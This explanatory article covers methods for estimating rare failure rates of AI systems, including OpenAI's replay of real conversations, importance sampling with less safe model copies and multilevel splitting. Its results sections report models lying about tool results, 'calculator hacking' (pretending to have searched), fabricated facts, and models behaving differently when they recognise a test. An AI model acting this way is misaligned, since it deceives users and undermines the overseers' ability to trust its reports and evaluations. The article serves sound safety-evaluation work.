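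An evaluator who knows what share $m$ of use is missing from the test can still bound the true failure rate, which lies between the weighted total for the tested cases and that total plus $m$. Suppose deletion requests are one case in 1,000. Leaving them out can hide at most 0.1 percentage points of failures, but if each could wipe the database, at a million units of harm, it can also hide an expected loss of up to 1,000 units per case. Some evaluators divide by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$, which hides the gap because it amounts to assuming that missing cases fail as often as tested ones.

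### Dangerous subgroups within a category

Weighting by category also assumes that each category has the same mix of cases in the test as in use. If the test includes only small refunds but some customers ask for large ones, the results can mislead an evaluator who has the share of refund requests right.

Researchers documented this problem in medical imaging before large language models became common. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that detects lung conditions, including pneumothorax (collapsed lung), on chest X-rays. The paper measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with the condition than to a random one without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

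| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Share of flagged cases that were real |
|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 60% |
| All | 0.87 | not given |

A chest drain is the usual treatment, and 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test had one. The model was good at recognising patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated, and much worse at recognising untreated patients, whose condition can kill them. A hospital that wants the model to find undiagnosed cases should give all the weight to the second row. (The AUC figures don't quite fit together. If all three comparisons had used the same X-rays of people without the condition, the overall figure would be about 0.91.)

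Nobody could have applied those weights at first, because the labels recorded only whether a patient had a pneumothorax. A radiologist found the subgroup while reviewing the model's errors, after noticing that many of the missed cases had no drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried grouping the X-rays automatically by how the model represented them internally. In the group with many errors, 17% of cases had drains, compared with 84% in the group with few errors. The same method failed to separate the subgroups that the researchers had identified in a set of bone X-rays.

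Subgroups are often too small to measure well. A model for detecting hip fractures found 98.1% of them overall but only 90% of the subtle ones, which made up 6% of the fractures and about a third of the misses. The model missed about four of the 38 subtle fractures, so its true miss rate on them could be anywhere from about 3% to 25%. A poor score on a subgroup also isn't always alarming. On the bone X-rays, a model did worst on degenerative joint disease, which rarely needs urgent attention.

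*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises test designers to define relevant subgroups and keep the information needed to identify them. It adds that subgroup evaluation is an important requirement for US Food and Drug Administration approval. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a 2026 review of AI in cancer pathology, still lists hidden stratification among the field's recurring failures.

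### Replaying real conversations

An evaluator with access to real use can avoid most of this weighting by drawing test cases directly from that use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. The accompanying paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gives the details.

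The method starts with a random sample of user messages from conversations with an earlier model. The researchers delete everything after each sampled message and call what remains the prefix. The new model then writes the next answer. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and language-model graders count the known kinds. The resulting rates are forecasts for the new model. After release, the researchers run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates with the forecasts.

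They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the results of a tool. The sample covers only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and it leaves out business accounts, file attachments, the Codex coding tool and API use. It therefore reflects the proportions of only part of OpenAI's traffic.

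The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the best test because the team finalized them before any member had seen the outcomes. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, and replaced it on 20 April with forecasts from an improved simulation. They first looked at the outcomes on 21 April. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One uses "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already used these for launch decisions, but they cover only nine categories of disallowed content. The other method assumes that each rate will be the same as the previous model's.

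Across the nine categories and three changes of model, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were in extremism, where no model had failed on any prompt, so they predicted no change.

Developers can't know before a release which rates will change that much, so the 92% overstates how far they could have trusted a given forecast. Over all 27 cases, forecasts from the simulation were right in 20 and those from the challenging prompts in 16. The simulation's accuracy when it forecast a large change is more useful for a launch decision. By the published, rounded rates, it was right in 10 of 12 such cases.

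### How accurate the forecast rates were

Across all 20 categories and three releases, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others in every model, and any method that gets this broad ordering right will correlate well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing the previous model's rates.

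The simulation also did not outperform the previous rates in the registered comparison. It scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). It scored better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in 3 of the other 9.

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 answers | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
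|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that the rate of lying about tools would triple, which couldn't have been predicted from the previous rate. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted a large fall in calculator hacking, but the rate tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

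The scoring rule penalises a forecast according to how improbable it makes the observed count, which gives common misbehaviours the most influence. The simulation was penalised more for fabricated facts, which it underestimated by a factor of 2.5, than for calculator hacking. The average score therefore measures whether the simulation predicts the bulk of misbehaviour better than the old rates do. A developer worried about extremist content should look at the row for that category.

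The comparison with challenging prompts favoured the simulation in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). However, Williams and colleagues corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes, and they say the result shouldn't count as confirmatory.

### Why the forecasts missed

A forecast can be wrong because users send the new model different requests, or because the model behaves differently in the simulation from how it behaves in use. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own real conversations. The total error then splits into two factors:

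$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{observed}} = \frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{simulated on new prefixes}} \times \frac{\text{simulated on new prefixes}}{\text{observed}}$$

The first factor is the prompt-distribution error, since only the prefixes differ. The second is the environment error, since the model and mix of prefixes are the same and only the simulation differs from reality. If one factor is above 1 and the other is below 1, they partly cancel.

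The largest errors came mainly from the test environment. If it had been perfectly realistic, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that sampled answers differently from the live service, and they have since fixed it.

This matters for weighting in general, because the formula assumes that a case has the same probability of failure, $f(x)$, in the test as in use. Correct proportions can't fix a test in which the system behaves differently, as models may when they recognise that they are being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% in every group of traditional tests.

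Agents are harder to simulate, because they act on files and websites that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead used another language model to imitate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. A third model judged which session in a pair was real. At first it mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the imitator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that date, past tool responses and read-only network services. The researchers had tuned the imitator against this judge, so the result doesn't prove that a new model would misbehave equally often in simulation and in real use.

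Prompt-distribution error was smaller, but it may not remain so. In many categories, misbehaviour rates varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models. Using only the latest conversations might therefore improve forecasts. However, OpenAI also changed its system prompts during these periods, which could explain some of the variation.

### Forecasts from public conversations

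Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's private traffic. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, WildChat. It contains conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access to older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models.

Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Outsiders also can't see a model's private reasoning, which the graders used to detect deception. When that reasoning was hidden, the average error for the deception categories was 3.1 rather than 2.5, a difference that could be due to chance.

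In a companion post, OpenAI reports that the forecasts got worse where current use has moved furthest from WildChat, especially for technical tasks and agents. Reweighting could help with topics that have become more common, but it can't supply long sessions in which an agent edits a company's code if the old conversations contain none.

### What a proportional sample leaves out

Even a very large random sample of conversations measures rare failures badly, though it measures common ones well. In a million conversations, a failure with a rate of 200 per 100,000 will appear about 2,000 times, enough to estimate the rate to within about 4%. A failure with a rate of 1 per 100,000 will appear about ten times, and the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear.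 The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%, and raising that to 95% would take 30 million conversations.

OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. New kinds of misbehaviour must be more common than that to be discovered. From about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, the team concluded that no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurred more often than about once in 35,000 answers, assuming the audit catches anything that appears at least ten times. The customer-service company's limit of one wiped database in 100 million cases is almost 3,000 times lower than that rate.

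OpenAI continues to use adversarial tests and targeted searches for this reason. Williams and colleagues also suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and using weights to correct for it. That would make better use of a fixed number of trials, but it still requires a source of relevant conversations. If a new model can use a tool its predecessor lacked, old conversations may contain no requests that would lead it to misuse that tool.

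## Oversampling dangerous cases and correcting for it

In a proportional sample, nearly all the trials test ordinary cases. An evaluator who knows which cases are dangerous, and how common they are in use, can learn more about them from the same number of trials with stratified sampling. The evaluator divides use into groups, tests each group separately, multiplies each group's failure rate by its share of use, and adds the results.

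Suppose a dangerous group makes up 0.1% of use and the system fails on 2% of it. The group then contributes 0.001 × 0.02, or 2 failures per 100,000 cases, to the overall failure rate. A proportional sample of 10,000 cases would contain about ten from this group and an expected 0.2 failures. If the evaluator instead draws 5,000 cases from the group, about 100 will fail, which is enough to estimate its contribution to within about 10%. A proportional sample would need five million cases to be as precise.

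The other 5,000 trials cover the remaining 99.9% of use. If none of them fails, the zero-failure bound still allows a failure rate of about 6 in 10,000 in that group, thirty times the contribution the evaluator has just measured. A proportional sample of 10,000 cases with no failures would have lowered that limit to 3 in 10,000. Oversampling therefore gives a much better estimate for the dangerous group but a looser upper limit for everything else.

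Statisticians have a rule for dividing the trials so that the overall estimate varies as little as possible. If group $h$ has a share $W_h$ of use and a failure rate $p_h$, the number of trials it should get is

$$n_h \propto W_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$$

The best division of trials between the dangerous group and all other cases depends on the failure rate among the other cases, which the evaluator knows least about. If one in 100,000 of them fails, the dangerous group should get only 4% of the trials, but if one in a billion fails, it should get 82%.

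### Importance sampling

Stratified sampling requires groups defined in advance. Importance sampling is more flexible because the evaluator can change the probability of each case. The evaluator draws cases from a *proposal*, a test distribution designed to make failures common. To correct for the skew, the evaluator multiplies each failure by its importance weight $u(x)/t(x)$, as before, and averages over all trials. Here $u(x)$ is the case's probability in real use, and $t(x)$ is its probability under the proposal. Over many repetitions, the estimates average out to the true failure rate if the proposal gives some probability to every case that can fail.

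Suppose one case in 100,000 fails, and sampling from a proposal distribution raises the failure rate to one in ten without changing the relative frequencies of the failing cases. Each sampled failure then has a weight of 1/10,000. In 1,000 trials, about 100 will fail, giving an estimate of 100 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000, to within about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need about ten million trials to produce 100 failures.

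An ideal proposal would do even better. If each case either always fails or never does, the ideal proposal draws only failing cases, in proportion to how often they occur in use:

$$t^*(x) = \frac{u(x)}{F} \text{ for cases that fail, and } 0 \text{ for the rest}$$

Here $F$ is the true failure rate. Every trial fails and has a weight of exactly $F$, so a single trial gives the right answer. But the evaluator would need a way to draw failing cases directly to sample from this proposal, and would need to know $F$, which the test is supposed to find, to calculate the weights.

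Practical methods approximate the ideal proposal distribution. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* uses the cross-entropy method, which draws some cases, shifts the proposal toward the ones that failed, and repeats. This suits a system whose failures are concentrated in a few kinds of input. The risk is that it shifts the proposal toward failures already found and possibly away from others.

### How a few large weights ruin an estimate

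With cases that always fail or never do, the variance of the estimate from $n$ trials is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{x \text{ fails}} \frac{u(x)^2}{t(x)} - F^2\right)$$

A failing case that is much rarer under the proposal than in use has a small $t(x)$ and can dominate this sum.

Suppose a customer-service agent can wipe the database in two ways, each of which happens once in 100,000 cases. One follows a deletion request and the other a request to merge two accounts. The evaluator thought only of deletion requests when designing the proposal, so under it deletion wipes happen in one trial in ten and merge wipes in one in a million. A deletion wipe therefore has a weight of 1/10,000 and a merge wipe a weight of 10.

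| Result of 1,000 trials | Chance of this result | Estimated wipe rate |
|---|---|---|
| No merge wipes | 99.9% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| One merge wipe | 0.1% | about 1 in 100 |

The true rate is 2 in 100,000. Of every 1,000 evaluators who ran this test, about 999 would report half the true rate, with a calculated error of around 10%, and one would report 500 times the true rate. The method is unbiased only because the one overestimate balances the 999 underestimates.

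*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* limits the weights by mixing the proposal with the real distribution. If a tenth of the trials come from ordinary use, $t(x)$ is at least a tenth of $u(x)$, so no weight can exceed 10. Without this limit, a merge wipe with a probability of one in a billion under the proposal would have a weight of 10,000, and finding one in 1,000 trials would raise the estimated probability to 10, which is impossible. But the mixture doesn't make merge wipes much easier to find. A test of 1,000 trials includes only 100 ordinary ones, and even if none of those fail, the failure rate could still be 3%.

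Long answers from language models make the weights even less stable. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the weight of the whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the original model is 1% more likely than the proposal to choose each of 1,000 tokens, the answer's weight is about 21,000. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) warns that even when the proposal has made the event common, the estimate can collapse because of "under-coverage", which means that the proposal gives too little probability to some of the ways the event can happen.

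### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting approaches a rare failure in stages. It needs a score $s(x)$ that rises as a case gets closer to failing. For a car, the score could rise as the gap to the nearest vehicle shrinks. The evaluator sets rising thresholds $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K$, with the last one marking the failure itself, and multiplies the chance of passing each:

$$P(s \ge L_K) = P(s \ge L_1)\prod_{k=2}^{K} P(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1})$$

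In a typical version, the evaluator runs 1,000 random cases and sets the first threshold so that the top 100 pass. The evaluator then makes small random changes to copies of those 100, rejecting any change that would put a case below the threshold, until there are 1,000 cases above it. A further acceptance rule keeps these cases in the same relative proportions as in real use. The evaluator sets the next threshold the same way. If the sixth threshold marks the failure, the estimated probability of failure is 0.1 to the power 6, or one in a million.

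This takes 1,000 trials for the first stage and 900 new ones for each of the other five, or 5,500 in total. If the cases at each stage were independent, the estimate would typically be off by about 23%, and ordinary sampling would need more than 18 million trials to be as precise. In practice the copies resemble the cases they came from, so the error is larger.

The method also depends on a useful score. An agent that wipes a database with one command may show no earlier sign that it is getting closer to doing so. Yang and colleagues point out that the perfect score for a partly finished answer would be the probability that it ends in failure. Before the model has written anything, that score equals the failure rate, so calculating it means solving the original problem.

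An approximate score of how likely a partly written answer is to end in the rare event can still help. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) compute such a score from a model's internal representations and periodically shift more of the sampling to the answers that score highest. They sample only from the original model, so they don't have to train a separate model to sample from.

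### Staging dangerous traffic

Researchers have used importance sampling to test physical cars. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues drove an automated car on test tracks and surrounded it with simulated traffic. The simulated drivers usually behaved like drivers in recorded traffic, but at critical moments they made dangerous manoeuvres far more often than real drivers do. A neural network learned when to make them. The researchers weighted the results by each manoeuvre's natural probability divided by its probability in the test.

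They reported that this sped up evaluation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. If the same gain applied to fatal crashes, Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles would shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), Liu and Feng argue that rarity hinders the development of these cars as well as their testing, because most driving data contain very little information about dangerous moments.

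The weights correct for the staged manoeuvres only as well as the traffic model describes real driving. If a load never falls off a truck in the model, that event has zero probability in both the natural and the staged traffic, so reweighting cannot account for it.

Language models are easier to test in this respect, because an evaluator with access to a model's token probabilities can calculate exactly how likely the model is to give a given answer to a given prompt. The evaluator still has to estimate separately how likely a user is to send that prompt.

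### The first tests on language models

Research on very low probabilities in language models largely began with Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), a paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. The paper estimates how often a model given a random string of tokens will choose a particular token next. The model always picks its most likely token, so only the input is random.

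Wu and Hilton tested models with one, two and four layers on eight kinds of random string. For each kind they chose 256 target tokens, with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Every method could use about as much computation as 65,000 runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would rarely have found the target.

The paper's two importance-sampling methods built proposals by calculating which input tokens would make the target more likely. One treated the positions in the string as independent, and the other used a random walk that could find combinations of tokens. The paper also tried methods that don't search for inputs. The better of these, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the model's internal state into two parts and assumes they vary independently. Pairing every first part with every second part turns $n$ samples into $n^2$ artificial ones, and the estimate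 is the share of artificial samples that would produce the target.

Importance sampling did best. Its simpler version worked better on smaller models, and the random walk worked better on larger ones. All the methods did better than ordinary sampling. ARC acknowledges that the setting is unrealistic, since the strings are mostly nonsense and a filter could easily block a single dangerous token.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found a problem in how Wu and Hilton compared the methods. Importance sampling often found no string that produced the target and returned an estimate of zero, which the scoring rule treats as an infinite error. Wu and Hilton therefore passed each method's estimates through a fitted curve before scoring them. The curve can turn a zero into a positive number, but fitting it requires the true probabilities,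 which an evaluator wouldn't have in practice.

Parulekar and Liu replaced this with a scoring rule that can handle zeros. For a true probability $q$ and an estimate $p$, the penalty is

$$B(q \mid p) = \int_q^p \frac{r-q}{(r+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dr$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty finite when $p$ is zero, and $\alpha$ sets how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, an estimate ten times too low and one ten times too high get the same penalty when $\alpha$ is 1.5. When $\alpha$ is 2, the low estimate's penalty is about 4.8 times as large.

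They also applied multilevel splitting to the model's internal state, scored by the target token's lead over its strongest competitor. With $\alpha$ at 1.5, splitting beat all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. With $\alpha$ at 2, quadratic logit decomposition beat splitting because it tends to overestimate. An evaluator deciding whether a system is safe enough to release might reasonably prefer overestimates to underestimates.

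This is good evidence that the ranking depends on the penalty, but it doesn't show which method would work on a modern model, since the largest model had only four layers. The reference probabilities are also uncertain for the rarest tokens, because they come from about 4.3 billion random strings, in which a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times. Splitting can also reach internal states that no real text would produce.

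### Rare harmful answers to a fixed request

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, studied complete answers instead of single tokens. For a fixed request, they estimated the elicitation probability, which here means the chance that one answer is harmful.

Before estimating anything, they measured how much repeated sampling finds. They sent five models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, without wording meant to get around the models' safeguards. For each request, they took one "greedy" answer, in which the model always chooses its most likely next token, and then 10,000 random answers.

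| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

False alarms by the automated judge add up over so many answers. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, 63% of requests with no harmful answers would appear to have at least one. The lower figures for Phi-4 and Olmo show that the judge's false-alarm rate on their answers was below that, but false alarms could still account for part of the increase.

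To reduce the number of samples, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, with an altered copy of the model as the proposal. The copy is more willing to comply with harmful requests. The weight of each harmful answer is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal:

$$\hat Q = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{proposal}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

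Here $k$ is the number of answers, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the judge considers answer $x_i$ harmful and 0 otherwise. A more strongly altered copy gives more harmful answers but differs more from the original, so the weights vary more. The researchers considered copies with different degrees of alteration, some blended with the original. They used the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the requests to choose one proposal for all the requests.

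Importance sampling matched the direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For instance, 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for invented facts and excessive agreement with the user, and it helped most when the behaviour was rare.

The comparison provides little evidence about probabilities much below 1 in 10,000, because it leaves out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answer (about 82% of requests for Olmo). Leaving them out also makes the remaining direct estimates too high for very rare failures. A request with a true probability of 1 in 100,000 enters the comparison only if direct sampling happens to find a harmful answer, and its direct estimate is then at least 1 in 10,000.

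Angell and colleagues nevertheless report some much smaller estimates. For one request, they estimate that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer 5 times in a trillion. Checking this by direct sampling would require about 200 billion answers for each harmful one expected.

Small changes in wording also matter greatly. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Even if the other 25 versions never produced a harmful answer, the average over all 26 would be 0.7%, nearly 8,000 times the figure for the original. An evaluator therefore can't infer much about the rate in use from an accurate estimate for one prompt without also sampling the ways people might phrase it.

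In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri blend a less safe version of a model with the original in varying proportions and measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request. The logarithm of that rate falls roughly in a straight line as the blend gets closer to the original. If equal steps toward the original cut the rate from 10% to 1% to 0.1%, the line predicts 0.01% at the next step. This line is fitted to different versions of the system, unlike curves fitted to the worst losses on record.

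On Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model, the method needed up to 30 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to separate requests that produced a harmful answer at least once in 100,000 tries from those that never did. This doesn't show that it estimates rates accurately, because a method can rank requests correctly and still get their rates wrong. The method also beat importance sampling, but only a version that used the less safe model without the tuning that Angell and colleagues did, so the comparison doesn't show which approach is better.

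### Overlong answers from commercial models

Most of these methods need a model's token probabilities or internal state, which companies rarely share. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RARETRAP, a form of multilevel splitting that requires only sending prompts and reading answers.

Splitting needs prompts that can change a little at a time, which is hard with text. RARETRAP starts from a list of random numbers and uses the vocabulary of a small second model to turn it into a 40-token prompt. A small change to the numbers changes some of the tokens. The score is the answer's length or repetitiveness. In the main tests of length, an answer counted as a failure if it reached 20,000 tokens, which is expensive to generate.

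For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, the thresholds were 878, 1,719, 8,118 and 20,000 tokens. A tenth of the cases passed the threshold at each of the first three stages, and about a third passed it at the last, so the estimate was 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 3 in 10,000. This took 3,700 prompts, and the same number of ordinary trials would have produced about one failure, too few for a useful estimate.

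The gain was much smaller for GPT-5.4. RARETRAP estimated a failure rate of 1.3% from 1,900 prompts, but at that rate ordinary sampling would have found about 25 failures with the same number of prompts. In nearly all the overlong GPT-5.4 answers, hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance, so the user would have seen no text.

Eshra and colleagues say that these rates are not estimates of how common the behaviour is in deployment. The prompts are strings of tokens that few people would send, and Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude. Using a different second model to generate the prompts also changed some estimates by a factor of almost 60. The rates are more useful for comparing models on the same set of prompts.

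The researchers checked RARETRAP's average estimates against direct sampling in four configurations, and the two agreed in all four. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities those checks covered.

### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

All these methods can give an underestimate with a small margin of error. Suppose the database-wiping agent's merge wipes now happen once in 10,000 cases in real use but once in a million under the proposal, as before. A test of 1,000 trials still has a 99.9% chance of containing no merge wipes. Merge requests are then in effect a missed mode, and the evaluator will report a wipe rate of about 1 in 100,000, give or take 10%, when the true rate is eleven times that.

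Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, observed this problem in tests of computer code. They studied models that had received extra training to make insecure code rarer. In one test, the model had to write code that compared two secret values without the time taken revealing anything about them. The researchers reversed the effect of the extra training and continued in the same direction, past the model's original state, until failures were common. They then made two estimates from one batch of answers, one by importance sampling and the other by extending a straight line as Pernice and Aranguri do.

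Importance sampling was more accurate for short expressions, where the failure takes only one form. For whole functions, failures took several forms, and the altered model didn't always reproduce all of them. Importance sampling then made some large errors. The straight line avoided these when the researchers measured it before failures became too common, but it isn't guaranteed to stay straight all the way back to the model being tested. In 37 of 41 tests, ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of independent direct measurements.

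Splitting can also lose a kind of failure. If merge wipes show no warning signs until the last step, they will score low in the early stages and the evaluator will discard them. The final stage may then contain only deletion wipes.

Some failures are practically impossible to find by searching. ARC gives the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a code that can't feasibly be worked backwards to the input. Importance sampling will practically never find an input that produces one chosen code, so it will estimate the probability as zero, even though the probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. This is why ARC is interested in methods that analyze a model's internals, although importance sampling did better in its experiments. A model trained to misbehave only after a secret password would pose a similar problem, but without such a simple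 way to estimate the probability.

### What the diagnostics can detect

Evaluators can check whether a few weights dominate the estimate by calculating the effective sample size from the failures alone, or by measuring how much of the estimate comes from the largest weight. If one failure out of 100 accounts for half the estimate, the evaluator should improve the proposal before trusting the result.

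In the database example, both checks would give the best possible result. All 100 failures are deletion wipes with the same weight, so their effective sample size is 100 and each supplies 1% of the estimate. But the checks examine only the weights of failures that occurred, so they cannot detect the missing merge wipes. Yang and colleagues use effective sample size to adjust their proposal during training, but they describe it as a diagnostic of the observed weights.

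The average weight over all trials, including those that don't fail, should be close to 1. A clear shortfall means the proposal rarely or never samples part of real use. But a test of 1,000 trials can't show this way that merge wipes are missing, because they are only one case in 10,000. Missing them lowers the average by 0.01%, while random variation moves it by about 1%.

Repeating the procedure with new random numbers shows how much the estimate varies, but nearly every repeat will have the same gap. Testing the method on events whose probability is already known helps more. Yang and colleagues did this on two small models for more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million, their trained proposals used only 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model. The 95th-percentile error, averaged across events, was a factor of about 16. That is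 impressive for so few samples, but too imprecise to confirm that a system is just within its limit. The known events also have to resemble the failure of interest, and many of the events in this test were simply the appearance of particular tokens.

A separate team can build a second proposal without looking at the first. If the second proposal gives a much higher estimate, the first has probably missed something. Agreement is weaker evidence that the first is complete, because both teams may have overlooked merge requests. The evaluator can also plant a known fault that the proposal's designers haven't seen and check whether the method finds it.

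Random trials from ordinary use are the only check here that doesn't depend on someone guessing how the system might fail, but they require the large samples that oversampling was meant to avoid. Ruling out missed failures at a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and ruling them out at the customer-service company's limit takes 300 million. An evaluator who can't run that many trials should report the estimate for known failures separately from the limit on unknown ones. In the stratified example, the evaluator would report 2 failures in 100,000 cases from the dangerous group and up to 6 in 10,000 from everything else.

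## Extrapolating beyond the worst case observed

Sampling methods measure only failures that occur in a test, even if the evaluator alters the model or stages the traffic to produce them. Extrapolation is an attempt to estimate failures worse than any observed. The evaluator measures how much worse the worst result gets as the test grows, then projects that trend to a much larger number of uses. Engineers do the same with extreme value theory when they have 50 years of river levels and must design a dam for a flood expected once in 1,000 years.

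### Fitting only the largest observations

When a standard curve is fitted to all the data to estimate outcomes beyond the worst observed, common cases determine which curve fits best because they make up nearly all the data. A normal distribution and a heavier-tailed one (Student's t with five degrees of freedom) can have the same mean and variance and look much alike on a chart of a few hundred results. Yet a result at least five standard deviations above the mean is more than 2,000 times as likely under the heavier-tailed distribution.

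Extreme value theory therefore ignores most of the data. The evaluator sets a high threshold and studies only the amounts by which results exceed it. A theorem by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan shows that for a wide range of distributions, these excesses approximately follow a single formula once the threshold is high enough. The formula is the generalised Pareto distribution, in which the probability that an excess is larger than $w$ is

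$$\left(1+\frac{\xi w}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale $\sigma$ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape $\xi$ sets how slowly the tail shrinks. At $\xi = 0$ the formula becomes $e^{-w/\sigma}$. Suppose a company studies its losses above $10,000 and $\sigma$ is also $10,000.

| Shape ξ | Chance that such a loss exceeds $20,000 | Exceeds $110,000 | Exceeds $1.01 million |
|---|---|---|---|
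| −0.2 | 33% | none (the maximum is $60,000) | none |
| 0 | 37% | 1 in 22,000 | practically none |
| 0.5 | 44% | 1 in 36 | 1 in 2,600 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 in 11 | 1 in 101 |

A negative shape means losses have a maximum. A positive shape means the tail is heavy, and $1/\xi$ corresponds to the index $\alpha$ in the Pareto formula for the share held by the worst cases. If the shape is 1 or more, the mean is infinite.

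The four shapes differ little just above the threshold, where most of the data are, but they differ enormously at higher values. A small error in the estimated shape can therefore change the forecast by orders of magnitude.

### Choosing the threshold

If the threshold is too low, ordinary cases distort the fit, but if it is too high, so few observations remain that the estimate is mostly noise.

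The evaluator can check in two ways whether a threshold is high enough for the generalised Pareto distribution to apply. The first is to raise the threshold and see whether the estimated shape holds steady, because if the distribution fits above one threshold, it also fits above every higher one with the same shape. The second is to plot the average amount by which outcomes exceed the threshold against the threshold itself. With a heavy tail, the plot is a rising straight line from the point where the distribution begins to apply.

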